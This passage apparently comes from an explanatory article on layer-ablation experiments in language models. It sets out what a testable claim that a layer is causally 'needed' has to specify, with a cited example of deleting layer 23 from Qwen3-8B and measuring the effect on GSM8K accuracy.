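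The deletion test only detects damage to the abilities it measures, though, and the engineer has to repeat it after each removal. The filter's success doesn't show what the intact model uses, because the filter would work equally well if the low-scoring layers did nothing or if other layers could compensate for their removal.

### What a claim of causal necessity must specify

Calling a layer "needed" or "not needed" without further detail leaves several questions open. A claim that others can test has to state four things:

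- **The behaviour**, including how large a drop counts as failure.
- **The input distribution.** A layer that matters on one text in a thousand will look unnecessary on a small or uniform sample.
- **The intervention**, including the tokens it applies to.
- **What else is removed or changed**, including any retraining.

Song and colleagues deleted layer 23 from Qwen3-8B and left the other 35 layers unchanged. They found that the model needs that layer to keep its usual accuracy on GSM8K, at least with some of the prompts they tried. This doesn't show that layer 23 performs the reasoning, or that the model would still need it after retraining.
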